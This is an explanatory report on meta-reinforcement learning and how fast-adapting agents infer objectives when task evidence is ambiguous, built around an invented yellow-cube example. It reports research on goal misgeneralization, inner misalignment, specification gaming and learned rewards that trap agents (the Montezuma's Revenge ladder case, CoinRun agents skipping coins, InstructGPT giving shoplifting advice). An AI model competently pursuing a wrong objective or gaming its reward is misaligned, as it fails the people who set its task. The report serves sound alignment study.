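# What objectives rapidly adapting meta-learned agents infer when task specifications are ambiguous

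## How an agent learns a new task in a few episodes

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) methods train an artificial agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward, is slow. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the paper that gave one of the standard meta-RL methods its name, reports that mastering a single Atari video game took tens of thousands of episodes (attempts at a task, from start to reset), or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player needed two hours. A meta-trained agent can learn a new task in a handful of episodes because it starts with knowledge of the sort of task it is likely to meet.

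A few episodes are often not enough to identify the new task. The agent still has to act, and when the evidence fits several objectives, what it retains from training determines which one it pursues.

### Tasks and families of tasks

Researchers usually define a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The full definition also includes a distribution over starting states, a limit on episode length, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

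Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a racing game. The state is what the driver sees plus the car's speed, the actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the reward is 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 otherwise. Changing how slippery the track is changes the transition probabilities, so each degree of slipperiness is strictly a different MDP, although nearly everything the driver knows about racing still applies. A task distribution is a collection of such tasks together with how often each one is drawn in training.

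In the racing game, only the physics varies. The tasks in a family can also differ in their reward functions. That case matters more for questions about objectives, because two tasks may look identical and obey the same physics but reward different things.

### The slow loop and the fast loop

Meta-RL runs one learning process inside another. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls these the outer loop and the inner loop. The outer loop draws a task from a distribution, lets the agent work on it for a while, and then adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that it learns better in future. The inner loop is the learning the agent does while working on the task. All the episodes an agent spends on one task, with its memory kept between them, make up a lifetime. Duan and colleagues call a lifetime a "trial", while other authors call it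 an "episode" and use "trial" for the single attempts inside it.

Write θ for the weights and p(M) for the task distribution. The outer loop then looks for the weights that maximise

J(θ) = E [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the average E runs over tasks M drawn from p(M), and the sum runs over every step of every episode in the lifetime. Summing over the whole lifetime is what makes exploration worthwhile. An agent can afford a poor first episode if it finds out something that pays in the later ones. Some versions leave the first few episodes out of the sum altogether, and agents trained that way take more risks in them.

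Methods differ in what the inner loop changes. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) updates the weights by collecting some experience on the new task and taking a few steps of gradient descent from a favourable starting point learned in training. Memory-based methods freeze the weights after training and change only the contents of the network's memory, which lets them adapt faster. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. With a gradient method, it might touch a hot stove several times before its estimates were good enough to stop it, while with a memory-based method it might need to touch the stove only once. However, memory-based agents often do badly on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. From here on, this report focuses on memory-based agents.

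### One lifetime, step by step

RL² is the simplest memory-based method. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, proposed much the same design in the same year. The agent is a recurrent neural network, meaning one that passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A lifetime in the version of Duan and colleagues goes like this:

1. The training program draws a task and clears the hidden state. The agent receives no label for the task.
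2. The agent observes a starting state and chooses an action.
3. The environment sends back the next state, the reward, and a flag that marks whether the episode has ended. These three, joined to the action just taken, are the network's next input.
4. The network combines this input with its old hidden state to produce a new hidden state, and from that come the probabilities of the next action.
5. When an episode ends, the environment resets to a fresh starting state. The hidden state carries over.
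6. After the last episode the program discards the hidden state. During training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm also adjusts the weights to raise the total reward per lifetime.

The agent's memory holds a running, compressed record of states, actions, rewards and episode endings, with no dedicated slot for a goal. Any objective the agent pursues in a given lifetime exists only in how its fixed weights turn that record into behaviour.

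Duan and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated mazes seen in first person. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a hidden target and a penalty of 0.04 for each step, and the maze and target stayed the same for the whole lifetime. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the next. They also tested it on bandit problems, rows of slot machines with unknown odds. With 5 machines and 100 pulls, the trained network averaged a total reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method with optimality guarantees. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to copy that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the slow training algorithm, not from a limit on what its memory could hold.

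Wang and colleagues found that the fast learning depends on including the reward in the network's input. When they removed it and left everything else in place, performance on their bandit tasks dropped to chance. In another test, one slot machine paid poorly, but the size of its payout revealed which of ten others held the jackpot. The trained agent played the low-paying machine once and then chose the jackpot machine every time.

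Wang and colleagues' most telling experiment copies a 1949 study by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and shuffled the objects' positions between rounds. Practised monkeys guessed on the first round and were right from then on. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with two photographs on a simulated screen, one worth 1 and the other −1, and tested the agent with frozen weights on photographs it had never seen. A successfully trained agent chose the rewarded photograph on every round after the first, whichever one it had tried first. Only 43% of training runs reached top performance with the better of two network designs, and 26% with the other. One outcome is enough to identify the rewarded photograph in this task only because every training task had the same form, in which one picture was rewarded wherever it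 appeared.

### Agents that estimate the task explicitly

An RL² agent has to infer which task it is in, but its design doesn't separate that estimate from the rest of its memory. Other agents represent the estimate separately. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) added a "belief network" to an RL²-style agent. They trained it to predict a description of the task, such as where the goal is, from the history so far. They could do this because the designer of a set of training tasks normally knows which task is running. A second network chooses actions from the current state and the belief network's output. The agent needs the task descriptions only during training. VariBAD, a well-known related method, doesn't need them even then, because it learns a hidden task variable by predicting rewards and next states.

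The two approaches are more similar than they seem. Beck and colleagues point out that the history an RL² agent receives is enough to compute the same estimate, so its hidden state can in principle encode it. An explicit estimate is easier to train and inspect, and it can represent uncertainty by spreading its weight over several tasks, but it still depends on the training tasks.

### Language models and their prompts

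A large language model given a few English words paired with their French translations, and then a new English word, will usually supply the French without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the same two-loop arrangement. Training on a vast range of documents is the outer loop, and adapting to the text in the context window, which serves as the model's memory, is the inner one. The paper also holds that any kind of sequence in which earlier material helps to predict later material produces some in-context learning. This broad definition includes working out what a pronoun refers to, which stretches the word "learning" a good deal, but it explains why a model trained only to predict text can pick up tasks at all. However, models sometimes do a task correctly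 even when the example answers in the prompt are random, a result the paper mentions, which suggests that the examples often call up a task already familiar from training.

Newer work trains language models to earn reward, not just to predict text. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used RL²-style training on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. Each lifetime was three episodes of one game, with the full transcript of earlier episodes kept in the context window, and the reward was the number of episodes won. On two games not used in training, maze navigation and the code-breaking game Mastermind, a 14-billion-parameter open model matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which the model also writes a reflection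 on its past attempts and uses it to adjust its strategy.

Such an agent can arise without anyone intending to build it. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) lists four conditions under which RL²-style learning emerges: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's own past actions, a memory that persists, and a distribution of tasks. These conditions are close to the default in RL. Even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks if the starting position is random, though the post describes this argument as somewhat pedantic.

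### How news of the task gets in

In RL² the agent learns its task from observed reward. Reward is direct evidence, but only about what the agent has tried, and it may be unavailable after training. Beck and colleagues describe a company that fits its laboratory kitchens with sensors for scratched counters and water damage but cannot afford to do so in every customer's home. An agent trained to work without seeing reward must rely on other observations, and may learn to maximise things that merely correlated with reward in the laboratory. This agrees with Conjecture's list, which requires only observations that correlate with reward. It also helps explain the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw, since payouts are the only evidence an agent gets from a slot machine.

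A designer can instead give the agent a description of the task, such as the coordinates of a target. The agent then doesn't have to work out the goal, provided it can interpret the description. It can't interpret an arbitrary code number for a task that never came up in training.

An agent can also learn a new task from demonstrations, though it must infer the expert's goal from the expert's actions. Hoppmann and Scholz report that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), a transformer-based agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, improves markedly on some new tasks after a single episode of expert play.

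Finally, an agent can adapt to a new task from instructions in ordinary language. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) modifies MAML so that a learned encoding of a written instruction, instead of trial episodes in the new task, adjusts the policy in one step. On BabyAI, a benchmark of simple commands in a grid world, the modified method matched or beat the baselines and took much less training time per iteration. Prompts for language models can also contain instructions, as well as worked examples, explanations and descriptions of a role to play, and often combine several of these.

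### The yellow cube

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which an RL²-style agent begins a new lifetime. In the first episode, it touches a yellow cube and receives a reward of 1. In every later episode, it chooses between a yellow ball and a red cube. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and these values stay fixed for the whole lifetime.

The agent has trained on many lifetimes of this form. In 90% of them, it was rewarded for yellow objects of any shape, and in the other 10%, for cubes of any colour. Both kinds of task began with the same episode, in which the object was a yellow cube and the reward was 1.

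So at the start of the second episode, the agent's memory contains one touch and one reward, which fit both rules perfectly. Unlike Harlow's monkeys, which had their answer after one round, the agent can't yet tell which rule is right. Suppose the person who set up this lifetime wants cubes. Their reward was accurate, but someone who wanted yellow things would have given the same one. The agent must now go to the ball or to the cube, and it has no evidence from this lifetime for choosing one over the other.

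## What an inferred objective is and when a specification is ambiguous

Suppose the agent goes to the yellow ball. We might say its objective is to reach yellow things, and researchers have offered two definitions of what that means. One refers only to the agent's behavior, and the other refers to a reward function that the agent has learned and represents internally.

### Objectives read from behaviour

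*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals by behaviour. A model's behaviour in a setting is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or "desire" it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and these goals can change from one setting to another. Touching the yellow cube in the first episode is consistent with pursuing yellow things and with pursuing cubes, while choosing the yellow ball over the red cube is consistent with pursuing yellow things but not cubes.

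In this report, an agent's inferred objective is the objective that best describes what the agent pursues after seeing the evidence about its task. A specification is ambiguous when that evidence fits two or more objectives that require different behaviour in at least one task. Such a task is called a distinguishing task, and the choice between the ball and the cube is an example.

The same vocabulary works for language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each one, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. This behaviour was consistent with the objective of asking at least one question and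 then answering, which fits all ten examples. The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, so the prompt as a whole was less ambiguous than the examples alone.

Saying which objective "best describes" an agent requires a measure of fit that allows for mistakes, because real agents are rarely optimal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes one. It takes a candidate utility function (a score for outcomes) and builds a set of model policies that pursue it at every level of competence, each as random as that level permits. The measure depends on how well the best-fitting policy in the set predicts the agent's actual choices, so an agent can pursue an objective imperfectly and still count as pursuing it.

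Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. They conclude that these measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. This seems right about the general question of what an agent wants, since choosing the yellow ball also fits "balls", "anything but red" and many other objectives. But we can observe which of two named objectives an agent follows when they conflict, and most of the experiments on this subject test that.

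### A reward function inside the agent

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, bases his definition on what the agent has learned to represent. *What is inner alignment?* modifies RL² so that the agent never observes its reward. At the end of each lifetime during training, the training program adds up the discounted rewards using its own reward function and adjusts the weights accordingly. After training, there is no reward signal at all. Leike calls this rewardless meta-RL. In his view, such an agent can do well only if it learns its own version of the reward function, which is usually implicit in the network and hard to inspect. The agent is "inner misaligned" if its version doesn't match the desired reward function on a task it meets after training.

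*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this set-up "unsupervised meta-testing" and reports that many methods for it remove rewards from the inner loop entirely. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2025) presents a method for this case, in which the agent infers the dynamics of a new task from a single attempt, for instance when a sensor has an unknown bias. However, the dynamics alone don't determine which outcomes are worth having.

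Leike's toy example is a set of slot machines that never show the agent a payout. Each pull returns a vector of numbers o, and the hidden reward is r = f(o) for some fixed function f. Suppose the vector contains two numbers, yellowness and cubeness, and f(o) is cubeness. In every training lifetime, the two numbers are equal. The agent learns to pull each machine once, compare the vectors, and return to the machine it rates highest. Its ratings come from an internal estimate of f, and the estimates "cubeness", "yellowness" and "the average of the two" all earn the same reward in training.

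After training, one machine returns (1, 0) and another returns (0, 1). An agent that rates machines by yellowness explores efficiently and has a working memory, but after trying both machines it settles on the first and earns nothing from it for the rest of the lifetime. In Leike's more general version, the new vectors come from a different distribution, where a neural network may approximate f poorly.

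In this example f is the same in every lifetime. The agent infers which machine is best, but the slow outer loop fixed its criterion for a good machine. The yellow-cube agent has to infer the rewarded property in each lifetime. Another of Leike's examples is closer to the yellow-cube case. A language model learns to play board games from written rules, with a new game in each lifetime. It must infer the goal from the description, and an unfamiliar style of description could lead it to play skilfully for the wrong goal.

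Leike's main empirical example is a maze experiment. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went for the star. Leike counts this as misalignment with respect to the goal of collecting gems, but concedes that it is "in a way" unreasonable to expect the policy to know how it should generalise. Nothing in training favoured gems over yellow things, so the concession is fair, but the result is still an agent that competently optimises for the wrong goal. A cleverer learner wouldn't fix the problem without more information, which is why Leike's proposed remedy relies on retraining with a trusted reward.

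To test the internal definition in practice, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no common trace. However, raw weights are hard to interpret, and most researchers instead examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

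Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes to a stated goal square. From the model's activations, a small neural network could identify the contents of about 70% of squares. It nearly always marked the true goal square as a goal, but it also marked some neighbouring squares. The model's moves changed when the researchers edited the activations across all layers at once, but not when they edited a single layer. So they could read the goal's rough location, which is much less information than a reward function, but couldn't show that the model was using it.

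For now, only the behavioural definition is usable. Leike's picture still helps us think about why an agent that sees no reward can steadily pursue an objective.

### One behaviour, many reward functions

Both definitions are limited by the fact that different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Even with unlimited observations of that behaviour, an observer can recover only a set of candidate reward functions, which is called partial identifiability.

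The standard example is potential shaping. Take any reward function R₁ and give each state s a number Φ(s), with Φ = 0 in states that end the task. Then define

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal. An agent that walks straight to a target might be rewarded for arriving, or for each step closer with an equal penalty for each step away.

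*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how large the set of candidate rewards is for many sources of data. An optimal policy is consistent with more rewards than those that differ only by potential shaping. Watching an agent that makes mistakes can narrow the set, if the observer knows how the mistakes depend on the stakes. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even such an agent's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a state-dependent potential.

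Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If all the candidates lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the agent will work, it doesn't matter which one is correct. It can matter when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so they justify the same behaviour. If the action later leads to B every time, its average reward is 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics differ between the two environments, rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can take any average value in the new one. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the state that follows an action, and it weakens under narrower definitions of reward.

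Knowing the reward function wouldn't be enough to predict an agent's behaviour either, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned the effects of each in its current patients. The paper constructs two internal models the AI could have, which agree on everything observed so far but differ on new patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Under one model, the first treatment has a 20% chance of a good outcome in these patients and the second has 80%. Under the other, the first has 80% and the second has 40%, so an observer who knows the AI's reward function still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

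*General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a result that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function from its optimal behaviour across multiple environments. Arghal and colleagues point out that the result assumes optimal behaviour, full observability and an observer who can design the environments, and that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. The result still supports testing agents in situations designed to distinguish between the candidate objectives.

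### Three kinds of ambiguity

So far only the observer has been uncertain, but the agent can also be uncertain about its task. Whether it can do anything about that uncertainty depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

**Ambiguity that exploring resolves.** *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) uses a task in which a simulated robot has to find a goal that could be anywhere on a semi-circle. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it is close to the goal and 0 everywhere else. A well-trained agent sweeps along the arc in the first episode until it finds the reward, and goes straight there in the second. The yellow-cube agent can also resolve its ambiguity by exploring, as long as it can see its rewards. If it spends one episode touching the ball and gets no reward, it has learned that cubes are what it is rewarded for.

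**Some ambiguity can't be resolved with the available data.** If the yellow-cube agent stops seeing rewards after the first episode, it can't learn anything more about the rule by touching objects. Dorfman and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in training data. They wanted to train a meta-RL agent "offline", using only logs recorded from ordinary agents that had each learned a single task. If an agent in one log gets a reward for going to a blue circle, and an agent in another gets a reward for going to a yellow circle, the logs could come from two tasks with one rewarded circle each, or from a single task in which both circles are rewarded.

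Dorfman and colleagues call this MDP ambiguity. The data are ambiguous if a single MDP, among those the learner considers possible, could have produced the logs of two different training tasks, given a suitable policy for each. More data of the same kind would not help. The logs are guaranteed to be unambiguous if, for every pair of tasks, the two logs share a state-action pair on which the tasks differ. Logs from tasks with sparse rewards often don't meet this condition, because each agent visits only its own goal.

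On the semi-circle, the trained agent inferred that the reward was at the first point it visited on the arc. This is understandable, because in its training logs the place an agent went was the place that gave the reward. Dorfman and colleagues fixed the problem by copying logs from one task and filling in the rewards that another task would have given, so that the new logs showed agents arriving at a spot and getting no reward. This works only if the tasks differ just in their rewards and the designer knows the reward functions. An agent that trains by acting, not from logs, can avoid the problem by visiting other points to check for the reward.

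Suppose every cube in training had been yellow and every yellow thing a cube. An agent that pursued yellow things and an agent that pursued cubes would both have earned full reward, so the outer loop would not have selected for agents that treat the two goals as separate possibilities. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training situation "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. In their example, a mouse should find cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of the maze. A mouse that heads for the corner does perfectly, so training does not discourage this. A well-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and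 agents later ran past coins placed elsewhere to get to the end.

A weak penalty for pursuing the wrong objective can have much the same effect as no penalty. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where apples were worth 1, colliding with a monster cost 1, and shields gave protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They had the information they needed to avoid this, since they had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but an agent that valued shields too highly had lost very little reward in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

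This last kind of ambiguity is the hardest for an agent to resolve by itself. The semi-circle agent searches because it learned in training that the goal could be in many places. An agent that never learned to separate two objectives has no such habit, and seeing the reward may not be enough to correct it. One agent that Shah and colleagues studied kept following a bad guide even though it could observe its own penalties.

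### Ends and means

When the evidence about a task comes from a person's choices, it is also ambiguous whether the person wants something for its own sake or because it leads to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

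Confusing the two can make an agent perform very badly, as their three-state example shows. The agent starts in a state with a reward of 0 per step. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay, or move to a final state with a large reward M, which sends it back to the start. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent's inferred reward function assigns 5 to the intermediate state, because people who reach it are visibly on their way to something good. Under that function, completing cycles earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there permanently and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

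Marklund and colleagues also show how such an error can arise. A common method of learning rewards from human preferences assumes that people judge short clips of behaviour only by the rewards inside them. If people also consider what each clip is likely to lead to, the method can mistake the long-term value of a state for an immediate reward. When Marklund and colleagues analyse comparisons of single steps, they find that this happens even with unlimited data. They see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key.

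The three-state example is designed to be sensitive to this mistake. It depends on having a valuable state that the agent can't revisit often and a stepping stone where it can linger. In other environments, rewarding progress can be harmless or even useful, and potential-based shaping rewards progress without changing the best policy. The confusion also applies outside meta-RL, to any agent that has to infer its task from demonstrations or preferences.

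### Wrong objectives, incompetence and wrong rewards

An agent can fail without having inferred the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for cases where, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The CoinRun paper's earlier definition required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward.

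The capability condition rules out plain incompetence. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Most cases are less clear, because an agent with the right objective and a poor picture of its surroundings can appear to pursue a different objective. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by decoding GPT-OSS-20B's map of a grid from its activations. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches could be luck, since there are only four directions, but many of the model's errors seem to come from a faulty map.

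Other errors were systematic. In one set of grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. An agent indifferent to the key would do so at most about half the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Random mistakes wouldn't lead toward the key this often, so a pattern in an agent's errors can be evidence about its objective.

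A wrongly written reward is a different problem. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers intend, the objective they build into training, and the objective that best describes the system's behaviour. Specification gaming occurs when the first two differ and the agent does what the wrong reward encourages. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the last two, and it can occur even when every reward in training was correct.

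It can be hard to tell which gap is responsible. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suggest that it had seen few harmful questions in training, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended objective did. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model had learned the objective that the feedback rewarded.

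In the yellow cube example, whether going to the ball is goal misgeneralization depends on what the agent does next. The reward is accurate and the agent can reach either object, so neither a wrong reward nor incompetence explains the choice. If the agent gets no reward for the ball and goes to the cube from then on, its behaviour over the whole lifetime is consistent with finding out which rule applies and following it, which is what the designers trained it to do. If it keeps going back to the ball, or can't observe that the ball gave no reward, it is competently pursuing the wrong objective. Even then, its first choice was reasonable, because yellow objects were rewarded in 90% of its training lifetimes.

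## How the training tasks become the agent's prior

Meta-training pushes an agent towards behaving as if it knew how often each task occurred in training and applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The yellow-cube agent was never given a list of tasks or told that yellow was the rule in 90% of its training lifetimes. Training only adjusted its weights to raise its reward. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this produces Bayesian behaviour, first for networks that make predictions and then for agents that act.

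### From average reward to a posterior

Prediction is the simpler case. Suppose a training program draws a coin for each sequence, with a bias chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and a network has to state the probability of heads before each toss without being told the bias. The network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the first two tosses are heads, its best answer is the fraction of training sequences starting with two heads in which the third toss is also heads. That fraction is 3/4, because coins that favour heads produce most of the sequences that start this way. After n heads in t tosses, the best answer is (n + 1)/(t + 2), the same as Bayes' rule gives. In effect, as Ortega and colleagues put it, Bayes' rule has already filtered the training data, so the network can fit a curve instead of solving a hard inference problem.

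A similar argument applies to an agent that acts. Let M be a task, p(M) how often training draws it, and h everything the agent has observed and done so far in its lifetime. Let Q_M(h, a) be the reward the agent can expect over the rest of its lifetime if the task is M and it takes action a next.

1. The outer loop maximises average reward, so the results in each task count in proportion to p(M).
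2. The agent chooses its action from h alone. Every lifetime that reaches the history h therefore gets the same response, whichever task is running.
3. Let P(h | M) be the probability that a lifetime in task M produces h. The part of the average that depends on the choice after h is the sum, over all tasks, of p(M) P(h | M) Q_M(h, a).
4. Dividing this sum by P(h), the overall probability of the history, doesn't change which action is best. By Bayes' rule, p(M) P(h | M) / P(h) equals p(M | h). So the best action is the one that maximises Σ p(M | h) Q_M(h, a).

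The agent's prior, p(M), is the rate at which the training program drew each task M. Its posterior, p(M | h), is the weight it in effect gives each task after seeing the history h. An agent that makes the best choice after every history is Bayes-optimal. It doesn't need to store these probabilities, as long as its actions match those given by the formula.

The agent's own choices don't count as evidence in this calculation. P(h | M) includes the probabilities of the actions in h, but these are the same for every M and cancel out, because the agent chose the actions without knowing the task. The logs that misled Dorfman and colleagues' semi-circle robot were different, because an agent's route in them revealed its task.

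Training may not reach the optimal policy described in the derivation. To reach it, the network must be able to represent that policy, its memory must start every lifetime in the same state and hold enough information, and the training algorithm must find the right weights. The policy is also optimal only for the mix of tasks in training. If a task M has p(M) = 0, its posterior stays at zero whatever the evidence, and a prior that suited training may be badly wrong for the tasks people later give the agent.

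The prior can also form without anyone choosing it. Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when a network with limited memory learns from one long stream of data. Each time the memory returns to the same state, a new lifetime in effect begins, and the condition of the data source at that moment acts as the task. The stream therefore determines the task frequencies. They warn that we can't easily control what such a network learns.

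### Bayes-adaptive decision processes

In step 4, Q covers the whole of the remaining lifetime, so an action can be worth taking for what the agent will learn from it. The usual way to formalize this is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which replaces the state s with a pair (s, b), the "hyperstate", where b is the current posterior, or belief. The reward for an action is the average of the rewards that the possible tasks would give, weighted by b, and the next-state probabilities are averaged in the same way. Bayes' rule then updates b to account for what happened.

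The agent still doesn't know its task, but each hyperstate and action now lead to the next hyperstate with known probabilities. This makes the problem an ordinary MDP, whose optimal policy is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original problem. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) notes that backward induction can solve this MDP by finding the best action for every hyperstate at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. The number of possible beliefs makes this difficult. *VariBAD* (2019), which introduced the method of that name, says that this kind of planning is intractable for all but the smallest tasks. Meta-RL replaces the calculation with training.

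A Bayes-optimal agent usually gets less reward at first than an agent that already knows the task. Hoppmann and Scholz explain that in the racing game it would drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which slows the first lap. In a grid with a hidden goal, *VariBAD* shows it systematically searching the squares where the goal could be. A common alternative is posterior sampling (Thompson sampling), in which the agent picks one possible task at random, in proportion to the posterior, and acts as though that task were the true one. In the grid, this means heading for one guessed square at a time, which can waste many steps.

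The value of information is what an agent gains by being able to base its later choices on what it has found out. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) traces the idea to Howard's 1966 work in decision theory. This value can't exceed the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the true task outright. Exploring is worthwhile when the information is worth more than the reward the agent gives up to get it.

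### The yellow cube over five episodes

Suppose the yellow-cube agent has five episodes left after the first. Both rules were certain to give the reward it saw, so P(h | M) is 1 for each. Its posterior for the yellow rule is 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9, the same as its prior, and a hundred more yellow cubes would not change it.

If the agent sees its rewards, it learns which object is rewarded as soon as it touches either one. Starting with the ball earns 5 in nine lifetimes out of ten. In the tenth, the agent gets nothing for the ball, switches to the cube and earns 4. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. If the agent doesn't see its rewards, its best policy is to take the ball every time. That earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average, because in one lifetime in ten the agent is wrong in all five episodes.

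| Policy | Expected total if the agent sees rewards | Expected total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the ball | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Start with the cube | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Posterior sampling | 4.82 | 4.1 |
| Know the rule in advance | 5 | 5 |

Seeing rewards therefore adds 0.4 to this agent's expected total reward. The agent gives up no reward to get this information, because the choice that tests the more probable rule also has the highest expected reward.

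Gathering information often takes time the agent could use to earn reward. Suppose the agent can't see its rewards, but a sign shows which rule applies, and reading it uses up a whole episode. With n episodes left, an agent that reads the sign earns n − 1. One that ignores it and follows the more common rule averages 0.9n, because that rule is correct in nine tasks out of ten. Reading the sign therefore earns more only if n is greater than 10. With five episodes left, the agent that reads it earns 4 and the agent that ignores it averages 4.5. So training favours ignoring the sign, even though one time in ten the agent then pursues the wrong objective for the rest of its lifetime. If the two rules were equally common, reading the sign would earn more whenever more than two episodes were left.

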